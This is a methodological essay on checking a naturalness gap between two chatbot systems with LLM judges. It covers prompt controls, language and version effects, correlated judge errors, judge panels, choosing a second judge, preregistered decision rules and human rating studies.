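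This test needs a control, because any addition to a prompt can move the ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gave two versions of a judge the same facts about each text, to test whether differences in information explained their different ratings. On one set of texts, irrelevant facts moved Qwen's scores by 0.33 standard deviations, while relevant facts moved them by 0.04. A team that adds a definition should also try a passage of the same length that doesn't define anything. If that passage also brings the judges closer together, the definition isn't the reason.

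### The language of the conversations

A judge that handles English well may miss what makes a message odd in Estonian. It can check grammar by fairly general rules, but it needs a lot of exposure to a language to detect grammatical phrasing that people don't use.

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) looked for such weaknesses using artificial customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote dialogues to the same specifications in each language, and GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues per model and language. They report that the six models ranked similarly across languages for grammar, readability and fluency, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.7 or more. For coherence, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude from this that coherence judging breaks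 down in these languages.

Their published averages don't support that conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and then Mixtral, with Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. Only models next to each other in the ranking swap places, so a tau calculated from the averages is at least 0.8 for each pair of languages. Chung and Freienthal may have calculated theirs differently, but until that is clear, the study is weak evidence that coherence rankings change with the language.

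The comments from their three Estonian raters are more useful for naturalness. The raters found the dialogues logical but too formal, with expressions that seemed translated from English, like the writing of a good second-language speaker. A judge trained mostly on English may not penalize such expressions, and may even favor them.

If A and B agree on English conversations but not on Estonian ones from the same systems, language is a likely cause. To check, a native speaker can write some natural Estonian messages and a stilted, literally translated version of each, and the team can see which judge scores the natural versions higher. Agreement between judges wouldn't rule out a language problem. When Chung and Freienthal gave Finnish dialogues to six judges, the scores were almost identical, which could mean that all six judged them well or that all six had the same weakness.

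### Model versions and reasoning settings

Judges A and B may be two versions of the same model, and a newer version can be either stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared old and new versions by having them score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a fixed set of 48 proposals, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3.

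A uniform change in severity wouldn't affect the gap between X and Y, but two of the other changes would. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher, so the gap between a strong system and a weak one would grow by more than one standard deviation even if neither system changed. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, which would eliminate almost any gap. It still wrote a specific, sensible explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed that the scores were nearly all the same.

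Some updates matter less. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four MiniMax releases and found no significant difference in accuracy between each release and the next. But even equally accurate versions can misjudge different conversations, so the gap may still change.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a check of about 200 calls before a team changes judge versions. Both versions score a fixed set of texts whose quality the team already knows. The team first checks whether more than half of the new scores have the same value, then whether the ranking of the texts has changed more than it does when the same version is rerun, and finally whether the average has changed. For a naturalness study, it makes sense to also check the gap between two known systems.

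Reasoning settings may also explain the difference, but their effect has no consistent direction. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same base. Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary one, had a DBG score of 2.6%, while the two trained to reason at length before answering scored 4.8% and 0.6%. When Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary judges to reason step by step, self-preference fell for some but rose for several Qwen models. If A ran with reasoning and B without it, the team should rerun A without it before drawing conclusions about the models.

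### Which tests to run first

The costs below are for the running example of 200 prompts and 400 conversations. After each test, the team recalculates the difference between the two gaps and its interval to see how much disagreement remains.

1. **Ratings the team already has.** These cost nothing. The team counts unreadable replies, looks for judges that give almost everything the same score, splits pairwise results by order, and plots the disagreement against length and other features that a program can count. To guard against chance findings, it is best to search on half of the prompts and confirm on the other half.
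2. **The other order.** If each pair ran in only one order, this takes 200 calls per judge. Pointwise ratings don't need it.
3. **Settings and versions.** Running a judge again with a different reasoning setting, or with its previous version, takes 400 calls each time.
4. **An unrelated judge.** This also takes 400 calls. If its gap matches B's and A is related to X, family preference becomes a serious candidate, and the team can add an unrelated system of similar quality as a control.
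5. **A definition of naturalness.** With the control passage, this takes 800 calls per judge.
6. **Edited conversations.** The team needs a model to make the edits, people to check them and 400 new ratings per judge for each feature, so it should edit only features that the earlier steps have made suspicious.
7. **Native speakers.** For conversations in a language that the judges may handle badly, the team has to find and pay people who speak it. If the judges disagree only in that language, this step should come before the edits.

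## What a second judge's verdict adds

If judge A rates X as more natural than Y and the team has no human ratings, the usual check is to run judge B on the same conversations. B's agreement adds less evidence if the two judges often make the same mistakes.

Suppose one of the two systems really is more natural, either could be the one, and each judge picks the right one 80% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

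$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}=0.94$$

Agreement has raised the team's confidence from 80% to 94%. If the judges share all their errors, they always agree, so B's verdict leaves the figure at 80%. Real judges fall in between. With a correlation of 0.44 between their errors, for example, agreement raises the figure to 87%. When two equally good judges disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. If $n$ judges have equally variable errors and every pair's errors have correlation $r$, the average of their ratings is as precise as the average from

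$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges.

| Judges | Errors independent | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.3 |

With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and no number of them is worth more than 2.3.

Even this can be too optimistic about a gap, because the correlation measures whether judges' errors rise and fall together from one conversation to the next and misses a bias that is constant across conversations. If every judge adds 0.2 points to all of X's conversations because X is polite, the average over a thousand judges still includes the full 0.2.

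### Nine judges worth about two

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on four sets of 1,000 items each. Three of the sets used language-inference questions. In two of these, the judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picked the better of two hypotheses. Each of these questions had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The fourth set, RewardBench, asked which of two chatbot replies was better and had a fixed answer key.

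| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine judges' majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

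On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

One explanation is that some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli controlled for this by grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them, but that accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy on MNLI. This probably understates the role of difficulty, because a question can be easy for people and hard for language models. The reason hardly matters to a team that wants to know how much a second judge would help, because errors on the same items don't cancel.

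Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the three inference datasets. That comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled human answers, which removes any habits that particular raters share, and because those same answers determine what counts as correct.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to naturalness, because all four tests have a correct answer for each item and most of the models were old by 2026. Judges agree less when there is no answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges from three developers checked whether reviews of scientific papers had caught planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on machine-learning papers. When the judges had to decide whether other criticisms were justified, which is a matter of opinion, the correlations fell to between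 0.37 and 0.53. Lower agreement doesn't show that their errors are more independent, since noise also lowers agreement.

Evidence from newer models on a more open task is consistent with Kohli's. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different developers reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

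### Repeating a comparison with another developer's judge

Kohli measured errors on single items, but a gap is an average over many. Judges that disagree with people about individual conversations may still get the average right if their errors cancel. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether the errors cancel, using 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena. In each battle, one user voted on two chatbots' answers. The battles covered 33 pairs of chatbots, drawn from nine.

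Five models judged every battle: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge had to choose the answer that better served the user's request, so the study measures general preference, not naturalness. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result was a tie.

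The study was preregistered, meaning that Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. They predicted that:

1. judges would often disagree with the vote on single battles (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the chatbots much as the voters did (median Kendall's tau above 0.8),
2. a conclusion that two developers' judges both reached would match the voters more often than one judge's conclusion,
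3. a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as voters need votes to settle which of two chatbots is better,
4. judges would disagree with the vote on the same battles more often than chance predicts.

The first prediction failed. The median kappa was 0.22, as low as expected, but the median tau was only 0.67. Two judges reached a tau of 0.89, which means each put 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the opposite order from the voters. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed. Tossing a coin for each pair would reverse about 18.

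For the second prediction, Han and Kim used the 23 pairs in which the voters significantly preferred one chatbot. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion about a pair if its preference was significant. For two judges together, both preferences had to be significant and in the same direction.

| Judge | Tau with the voters' ranking | Conclusions on the 23 pairs | Conclusions that match the voters |
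|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | – | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |

This test used only the three cheapest judges, one per developer. The share of their conclusions that matched the voters', which Han and Kim call precision, averaged 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 for pairs. The prediction held, but all of the improvement came from Luna. Half of Luna's conclusions were wrong, and requiring a second judge to agree removed six of those seven.

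Pairing the better judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, added nothing, because each alone had reached the same 22 correct conclusions and the same wrong one. A team that started with Haiku and used Luna as a check would have kept only 7 of the 22 correct conclusions, and it would still have kept the wrong one because Luna made the same mistake. With Luna in the pair, only 8 of the 23 comparisons (35%) had any conclusion.

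The third prediction held for every judge except Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to reliably match the voters' direction on 22 of 23 pairs, while the voters needed 50 or more votes on eight of them. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna never reliably matched the voters' direction on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts each.

The fourth prediction also held. In battles where none of the three cheap judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% that independent errors would produce. Han and Kim point out that this is hard to interpret because each battle has only one vote. If one user in five votes for the answer that most readers would find worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with the vote on 20% of battles without making an error, whereas independence would predict 0.2³, or 0.8%.

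A related analysis has the same difficulty. In September 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that model judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Han and Kim cite further results from this work, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4%, because if 70% of readers prefer an answer, a judge that picks it will match a single reader's vote only 70% of the time. Still, the result doesn't support treating a unanimous panel as near-certain evidence of what a given reader will prefer.

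Han and Kim disclose two changes they made after fixing the plan. After seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, they dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because it would have needed another hosting account. They also changed how the majority vote handles ties and missing verdicts, which didn't affect any of the four predictions. The dropped judge matters more because it would have been a fourth judge in the cross-developer comparison, where the finding depends on one bad judge out of three.

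Luna's poor result may also come from running with reasoning turned off, though Han and Kim can't say whether the model or the setting caused it. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting alone doesn't make a judge bad, but it may hurt some models more than others. The study also covers only nine chatbots and didn't test replication between the larger models of different developers. None of its percentages is a reliable forecast for naturalness. The difference between a check that removes a bad judge's errors and one that repeats a good judge's errors does seem likely to carry over.

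### When both judges find the gap

If A and B both rate X as significantly more natural than Y, that is good evidence against explanations that involve only A, such as a quirk of one model version or a preference for X because A belongs to the same family. If A were an undetected Luna, B's verdict would probably have differed from A's.

The second judge's agreement is weaker evidence against bad luck in the choice of conversations, because both judges rated the same ones. Suppose X and Y are equally natural in general, but the 200 prompts happened to suit X, so A found a significant gap by chance. If B's ratings were unrelated to A's, B would find a significant gap in the same direction 2.5% of the time. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, B would do so about 18% of the time. To check for this, the team needs new prompts, but the same two judges can rate the new conversations.

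Agreement also does not rule out a bias that the judges share, such as one toward polished messages. In the group chats, for example, the three judges agreed well with each other but poorly with people. The team can therefore report that two judges from different developers rated X as more natural, but it needs human ratings to claim that people would find X more natural.

### When only one judge finds it

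If A's results show a gap and B's don't, the team first has to test the difference between the two gaps. In the close case from earlier, B's results neither confirm nor contradict A's.

In the wide case, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.02, the judges really differ. B may be unable to detect the gap, so its result doesn't show that A was wrong, though many readers will take it as a failed replication. For example, Haiku found a preference on all 23 pairs and Luna on only 14. On the other 9, the voters agreed with Haiku every time.

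The team can test whether B can detect a gap by giving it a known one. If B can't distinguish Y's conversations from stiffly formal rewrites of them, its failure to distinguish X from Y is very weak evidence that no gap exists. If B does well on such pairs and still finds no gap between X and Y, A's result is more doubtful, and the causes in the previous section are worth testing.

### When the judges find opposite gaps

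Suppose judge A's naturalness gap favours system X by 0.30, judge B's favours system Y by 0.20, and both gaps are significant. The average is 0.05 in favour of X, which matches neither judge's result and could wrongly suggest that the systems are about equal. The team should publish both gaps and not claim that either system is more natural until it knows why the judges differ.

If two judges find gaps in opposite directions, at least one is wrong about the direction, unless they applied different criteria for "natural". In that case, both may be right, each about a different quality.

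Haiku and Luna reached opposite conclusions on 6 of the 23 pairs, and the voters agreed with Haiku on all 6. A team that had started with Luna would have seen Haiku as the dissenting judge and could not have learned from the two sets of verdicts that Haiku was the better one.

A dissenting judge can be right even when most judges disagree with it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on feedback about faulty school programming exercises. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Suppose half of the feedback is wrong, and two judges with rates of exactly 96% and 25% make independent errors. They would disagree on 37.5% of the wrong items and 7.7% of the correct ones, so when they disagree, the judge that objects would be right 83% of the time.

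Something similar could happen with naturalness if most models rate fluent, helpful text highly and only one marks it down when nobody would send it. The team can look for this by reading the conversations on which the judges differ most, with the system names hidden. If B's objections are repeatedly about real oddities, such as a pharmacy customer who thanks the assistant for its "comprehensive response", the team has a reason to take B's verdict seriously even though most judges disagree. A few people should read the same conversations, since one reader may share B's preferences.

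### When neither judge finds a gap

Two non-significant results don't show that X and Y are equally natural, so the team still needs the equivalence test under both judges. The second judge adds less evidence than an independent test would because it rates the same conversations. Suppose the true gap under each judge is just large enough to be detected 80% of the time, so each misses it 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their results were independent, but about 9% of the time if the results had a correlation of 0.5.

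Both judges may also be unable to detect the difference, for example if the conversations are in Estonian. So the test with deliberately worsened conversations is just as useful when the judges agree that there is no gap.

### Panels of judges

Many teams use more than two judges. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes language-model judging as increasingly the default way for companies to evaluate AI systems, often with several judges at once. Averaging their verdicts is meant to partly cancel out each model's quirks. Verga et al. (2024), the paper that popularised such panels, found that groups of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets.

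This doesn't conflict with Kohli's finding that the best single judge matched or beat the panel because, as Kohli explains, the earlier paper compared panels with the average judge. A panel usually beats its average member but often loses to its best one. *ReviewMap* (2026), which used panels to classify comments from peer reviews, also notes that a panel doesn't necessarily outperform every model in it.

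A team without human ratings doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's study, a team that picked one of the five judges at random had a one in five chance of getting Luna, whose conclusions were wrong half the time. Using the majority verdict of all five avoided that risk and was right in 20 of 21 cases, slightly worse than Haiku alone but far better than Luna.

Majority voting doesn't protect against a weakness that most of the judges share. If five judges each approve wrong feedback 75% of the time, as in the AICET example, a majority of them approves about 90% of it, even if their errors are independent. Voting makes the result worse because each judge is wrong more often than right on those items.

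A poor member can also reduce accuracy. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the nine judges made Kohli's panel more accurate. Extra members add little, since the effective number of judges averaged 1.96 in random groups of five, against 2.18 for all nine.

More elaborate voting may recover some of what correlation costs. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a method that estimates two things from the votes alone: how reliable each judge is, and how often each pair agrees beyond what their reliability would predict. Votes from judges that tend to agree anyway then count for less. With ten judges, the accuracies were:

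| Task | Simple majority | Weighted by reliability | Also adjusted for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved passage relevant? | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Is a text toxic? | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Summary assessment | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 |

The last column gives the best result among several versions of the method, so it probably overstates the improvement a little. Still, the improvements are large, and larger than those Kohli found. Kohli tried three other methods, and the stable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost to correlated errors. The two studies used different judges, tasks and methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

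The pattern of agreement between judges can carry more information than their votes. Balasubramanian gives an example with three judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Two of them tend to agree when the true answer is "no" and to disagree when it is "yes". If both vote "yes", a simple majority gives "yes", but their agreement is evidence for "no".

No method that uses only votes can remove a bias that all the judges share. If ten judges all reward politeness, their votes look the same as they would if polite conversations really were more natural. The Amazon method also handles only two-way judgments and needs enough items to estimate how each pair of judges behaves.

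For a naturalness gap, it is usually simpler and better to publish the gap under each judge and give the average only as a summary. If three of four judges put the gap near 0.30 and the fourth puts it at −0.10, the average of 0.20 doesn't show the most important fact, which is that the fourth judge's gap has the opposite sign. A vote leaves out even more, because the count is three to one whether the fourth judge's gap is −0.01 or −0.50.

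The judges should also work separately. According to Newsroom America, when the models in Wei and colleagues' study read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Discussion can therefore increase agreement among judges without adding evidence.

### Choosing the second judge

Taking the second judge from a different developer, as is usually advised, protects against family preference but adds less independence than one might hope. On MNLI, Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

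Han and Kim's results show the same thing for leans. They measured how much more each judge favoured a developer's chatbots than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Judge | Anthropic's chatbots | Google's | OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Flash-Lite (Google) | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
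| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

Haiku's leans are almost the same as Flash-Lite's, although different companies made the two models, and quite unlike those of Sonnet, which is in Haiku's own model family. A team that used Haiku and Flash-Lite to check each other would therefore have learned little more from their agreement than from either verdict alone. Similar judges aren't necessarily bad ones, though, since these two also matched the voters best.

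The second judge should be unrelated to both X and Y. A different brand name doesn't guarantee that, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found that judges favour these "student" models when they are related to the model that wrote the training text. If X learned from conversations written by a GPT model, a GPT judge is related to X even if another company built X. The team should ask which models generated the training data for both systems, and say so in its report if it can't find out.

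A judge's relationship to the models it rates sometimes does little harm because it is the same on both sides of the comparison. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) used GPT-4o to rate advice from eight models, including GPT-4o itself. They compared two ways of prompting the same eight models, so a preference for GPT-4o's writing should raise both averages by similar amounts. That preference would matter much more in a comparison between GPT-4o and another model.

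A second judge also has to be good enough at the task, or its disagreement will lead researchers to reject correct results, as Luna's did. Size and price are poor guides to this ability, since Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters better than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they didn't test this.

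A consistent judge doesn't necessarily match the voters either. Opus was the judge least affected by the order of the answers, yet it matched the voters on fewer pairs than Haiku. When the researchers repeated some battles, the judges that matched the voters better were also more consistent, from 100% identical verdicts for Flash-Lite down to 81% for Luna. But the two most consistent judges in these repeats were also the only ones run at temperature zero, so this pattern can't be taken as a general rule.

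A better test is a small set of pairs with a known answer, such as real messages and stilted rewrites of them. It should include many bad examples that read fluently, because the models in the AICET study would have looked excellent if tested only on correct feedback. A small sample with human ratings is better still.

Finally, the team should choose the second judge before it sees any results. If A found its gap by luck, one second judge would still agree about 18% of the time. If the team can try three judges and report whichever agrees, the chance of a false confirmation can be as high as 46%.

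### Writing the rule in advance

A rule for the second judge should state what has to hold when the judge changes. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful example. It describes a simulated user built for testing companion chatbots. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative and reveal their troubles to any chatbot that asks, so this one reveals personal matters only after the chatbot has responded well.

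The main judge was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes from a different family than the models the simulators were built on. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also rated three versions of the simulator on the same items, only to check whether the signs and order of the results changed with the judge. Changes in the sizes of the differences did not count as a failure.

Two of their other rules also suit naturalness gaps. In one test, people tried to tell the simulated user from a real one. Their success would refute the claim that the two were indistinguishable, but their failure would not prove it. A second judge's verdict should be treated the same way, since its disagreement can undermine a claim more firmly than its agreement can establish one.

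The other rule says that a replacement simulator must preserve both the ranking of 12 chatbots and the level of their scores. When GPT-5.1 played the user, the ranking barely changed but every score rose, which a check of the ranking alone would have missed. The higher scores wouldn't change a gap, but they would matter to a team that compared its own scores with published ones.

For X and Y, a complete rule could read as follows:

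- Judge B is a named version of a named model, unrelated to either system, and rates all 400 conversations with A's instructions.
- Before rating them, B compares 30 natural messages with stilted rewrites. If it prefers the natural version fewer than 27 times, a named reserve judge takes its place.
- If both judges find a significant gap in favour of X, the team reports that X was more natural under both and gives both sizes.
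- If the judges find significant gaps in opposite directions, the team makes no claim about which system is more natural.
- If only one judge finds a significant gap, the team tests the difference between the two gaps. It reports a judge-dependent gap if that difference is significant and an inconclusive result if it isn't.
- If neither finds one, the team reports a negligible gap only if both judges' 90% intervals lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

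The threshold of 27 is a judgment call, and another team might reasonably choose a different one. If the plan has to change later, for instance because a company retires judge B, the team should record the date, the reason and which results it had already seen, as Han and Kim did.

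## Checking the gap against human ratings

Human ratings are needed to show whether people find X more natural than Y, because language model judges may all share a bias, however many are used. If a good sample of X's likely users compares the conversations and mostly picks Y as more natural, then X isn't more natural to them, even if the judges rated X much higher.

Human ratings don't settle every dispute. The raters may disagree too much to support a conclusion, or several ratings of the same conversation may be reasonable. The raters may also be unlike the people the claim is about, or they may have only read the conversations, while users would take part in them.

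### When raters disagree

Listeners agree less about which clip they prefer as speech systems improve. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, compared automatic scores for synthetic speech with listeners' preferences in six collections of recordings. In the collection with the most audible faults, they split each pair's listeners into two random halves, and the majorities of the two halves picked the same clip 81% of the time. For four commercial systems with clean audio, the majorities matched only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Each of these systems also won between 49% and 51% of the votes. More listeners wouldn't have produced a winner among them, because the listeners had no shared preference.

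Models often agree with each other more than people do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three people rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, and each judge's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a shared pattern of their own. That may be true, but a noisy human average also limits how high those correlations can go. If single raters agree at $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

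$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

which is 0.23 for three raters at 0.09. Even a judge that knew the true quality would then correlate with the average at only about $\sqrt{0.23}=0.48$. A team should compare its judge with that ceiling instead of with 1.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result. Two leading models gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, while the kappa between human raters was 0.17. The paper proposes using fewer labels, wording the criteria as conditions that a rater can check, and requiring a minimum human kappa before comparing any judge with the raters.

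A coefficient can also be low when raters mostly agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% had the label raters were looking for. The raters gave the same answer more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45. The same thing happens when nearly every conversation gets a 4 or a 5.

Low alpha can reflect real disagreement between raters, even when most ratings are high. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people and a Gemini model rate 209 recordings of calls with a customer-service voice agent. For speech clarity, alpha among the three people was −0.15. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to ratings crowding at the top of the scale, and note that the judge was within one point of the human average on 91% of recordings.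 But averaging hides differences between raters. The three people were within one point of each other on only 51% of recordings, and their individual averages ranged from 3.74 to 4.85, so much of the disagreement was real. A team should publish the plain agreement between its raters next to the chance-corrected figure.

### Conversations with several defensible ratings

Raters may also disagree because more than one answer is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, "I'd be delighted to assist you" is natural from a hotel receptionist but odd from a friend. If the instructions don't mention who is speaking, a rater could reasonably answer either way.

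Most studies make raters choose one answer, which loses information. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a message natural and 40 don't. All 100 may have been sure, or 20 may have been sure it was natural while the other 80 thought both answers reasonable and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the raters' full views from forced choices unless the instructions cover cases where both answers apply, for example with a "maybe" option.

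Their alternative is to have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. They compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factuality. The judge that best matched people's forced choices was up to 30% worse than the one that best matched the fuller answers. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by the fuller answers but seventh of eight by forced choice.

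Indeterminacy shifts the gap only if it affects the two systems differently. Suppose that 30% of X's messages and 10% of Y's could go either way, and that people call half of these messages natural while the judge calls none of them natural. The judge then understates X's share of natural messages by 15 percentage points and Y's by 5, so the gap it reports (X's share minus Y's) is 10 points too low. The team can reduce the problem by telling the raters and the judge who is speaking and in what situation.

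### Taking part and reading

A person taking part in a conversation has a purpose, feels the delays and can't go back over earlier turns. A reader of the transcript doesn't feel the delays but can easily notice that the assistant opened four replies in the same way. The two can therefore disagree about whether X is more natural.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of rating in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. For the first, they used speakers' survey answers to score the success of 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. The best judge's correlation with these scores was 0.32. For the second, outside raters compared 200 calls about flight bookings, in which the caller spoke to one of four AI systems or to a person. A rater agreed with the other raters' verdict on which speaker sounded more human 86.7% of the time. The best judge agreed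 with the raters 67.2% of the time. Always picking the shorter call agreed with them 60.4% of the time, which was as good as or better than most of the judges.

The study can't show how much speakers and outside raters differ, because the two groups rated different conversations on different questions. Until someone measures that difference, a team with transcript ratings should claim only that X's transcripts read as more natural. To claim that users experience X as more natural, the team needs to have people talk to both systems in random order and then ask them how natural each one felt.

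### Do human evaluations reproduce?

A second team that repeats a human evaluation can get the opposite result. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three evaluations that two other teams each repeated as exactly as possible. In all three cases, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it. In an evaluation of basketball reports, for example, the original raters and those in one repeat ranked reports from a simple template last for grammar, coherence and conciseness, while raters in the other repeat ranked them first.

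Huidrom and Belz chose these cases because the repeats conflicted, so the cases don't show how often repeats conflict. They also had groups of language models do the ratings, and the models' ratings supported the original result every time. They suggest using models to decide between conflicting human results. That may work for basketball reports, but a team checking whether its judges share a bias can't use judges to choose which human ratings to believe, so it needs new human raters.

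### Running the study

The raters should resemble the people the claim is about, so a pharmacy chatbot for the general public needs raters from the general public. It also needs enough of them. People differ in how much they favour X, and rating more conversations doesn't average that out. If the gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of $\tau$, then for $n$ ratings divided equally among $m$ raters,

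$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, 1.2 in the running example. With 200 ratings and $\tau=0.2$, the standard error is 0.143 for three raters and 0.089 for 50. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, recruited 151 people online and gave each two practice items with feedback, which is a practical model for a study of this kind.

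Each rater should see X's and Y's conversations on the same prompts, so that the rater's severity cancels out. The team should draw those prompts at random rather than send people only the pairs on which the judges disagree, because the average gap on those pairs isn't the average gap overall. A separate, deliberately varied sample is useful for finding where a judge fails. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) chose 100 pairs to cover the full range of the judge's gaps, including near-ties. It used paired comparisons because listeners drift in how they use a scale from 1 to 10.

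Raters shouldn't know which system produced a conversation or how the judge scored it, and the order within each pair should be random. Sayyad and colleagues hid the judge's scores, didn't reveal which recordings contained deliberate faults, and gave each rater the recordings in a different order. Their raters also scored five practice recordings and met to discuss their disagreements. Such a meeting helps when the question is technical, but for naturalness it may teach raters an interpretation that ordinary users don't share, so written examples are probably safer.

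Raters need a "no difference" option, and the judge should have the same one. Without it, raters who hear no difference have to guess, which adds noise, and some will fall back on a habit such as picking the first conversation.

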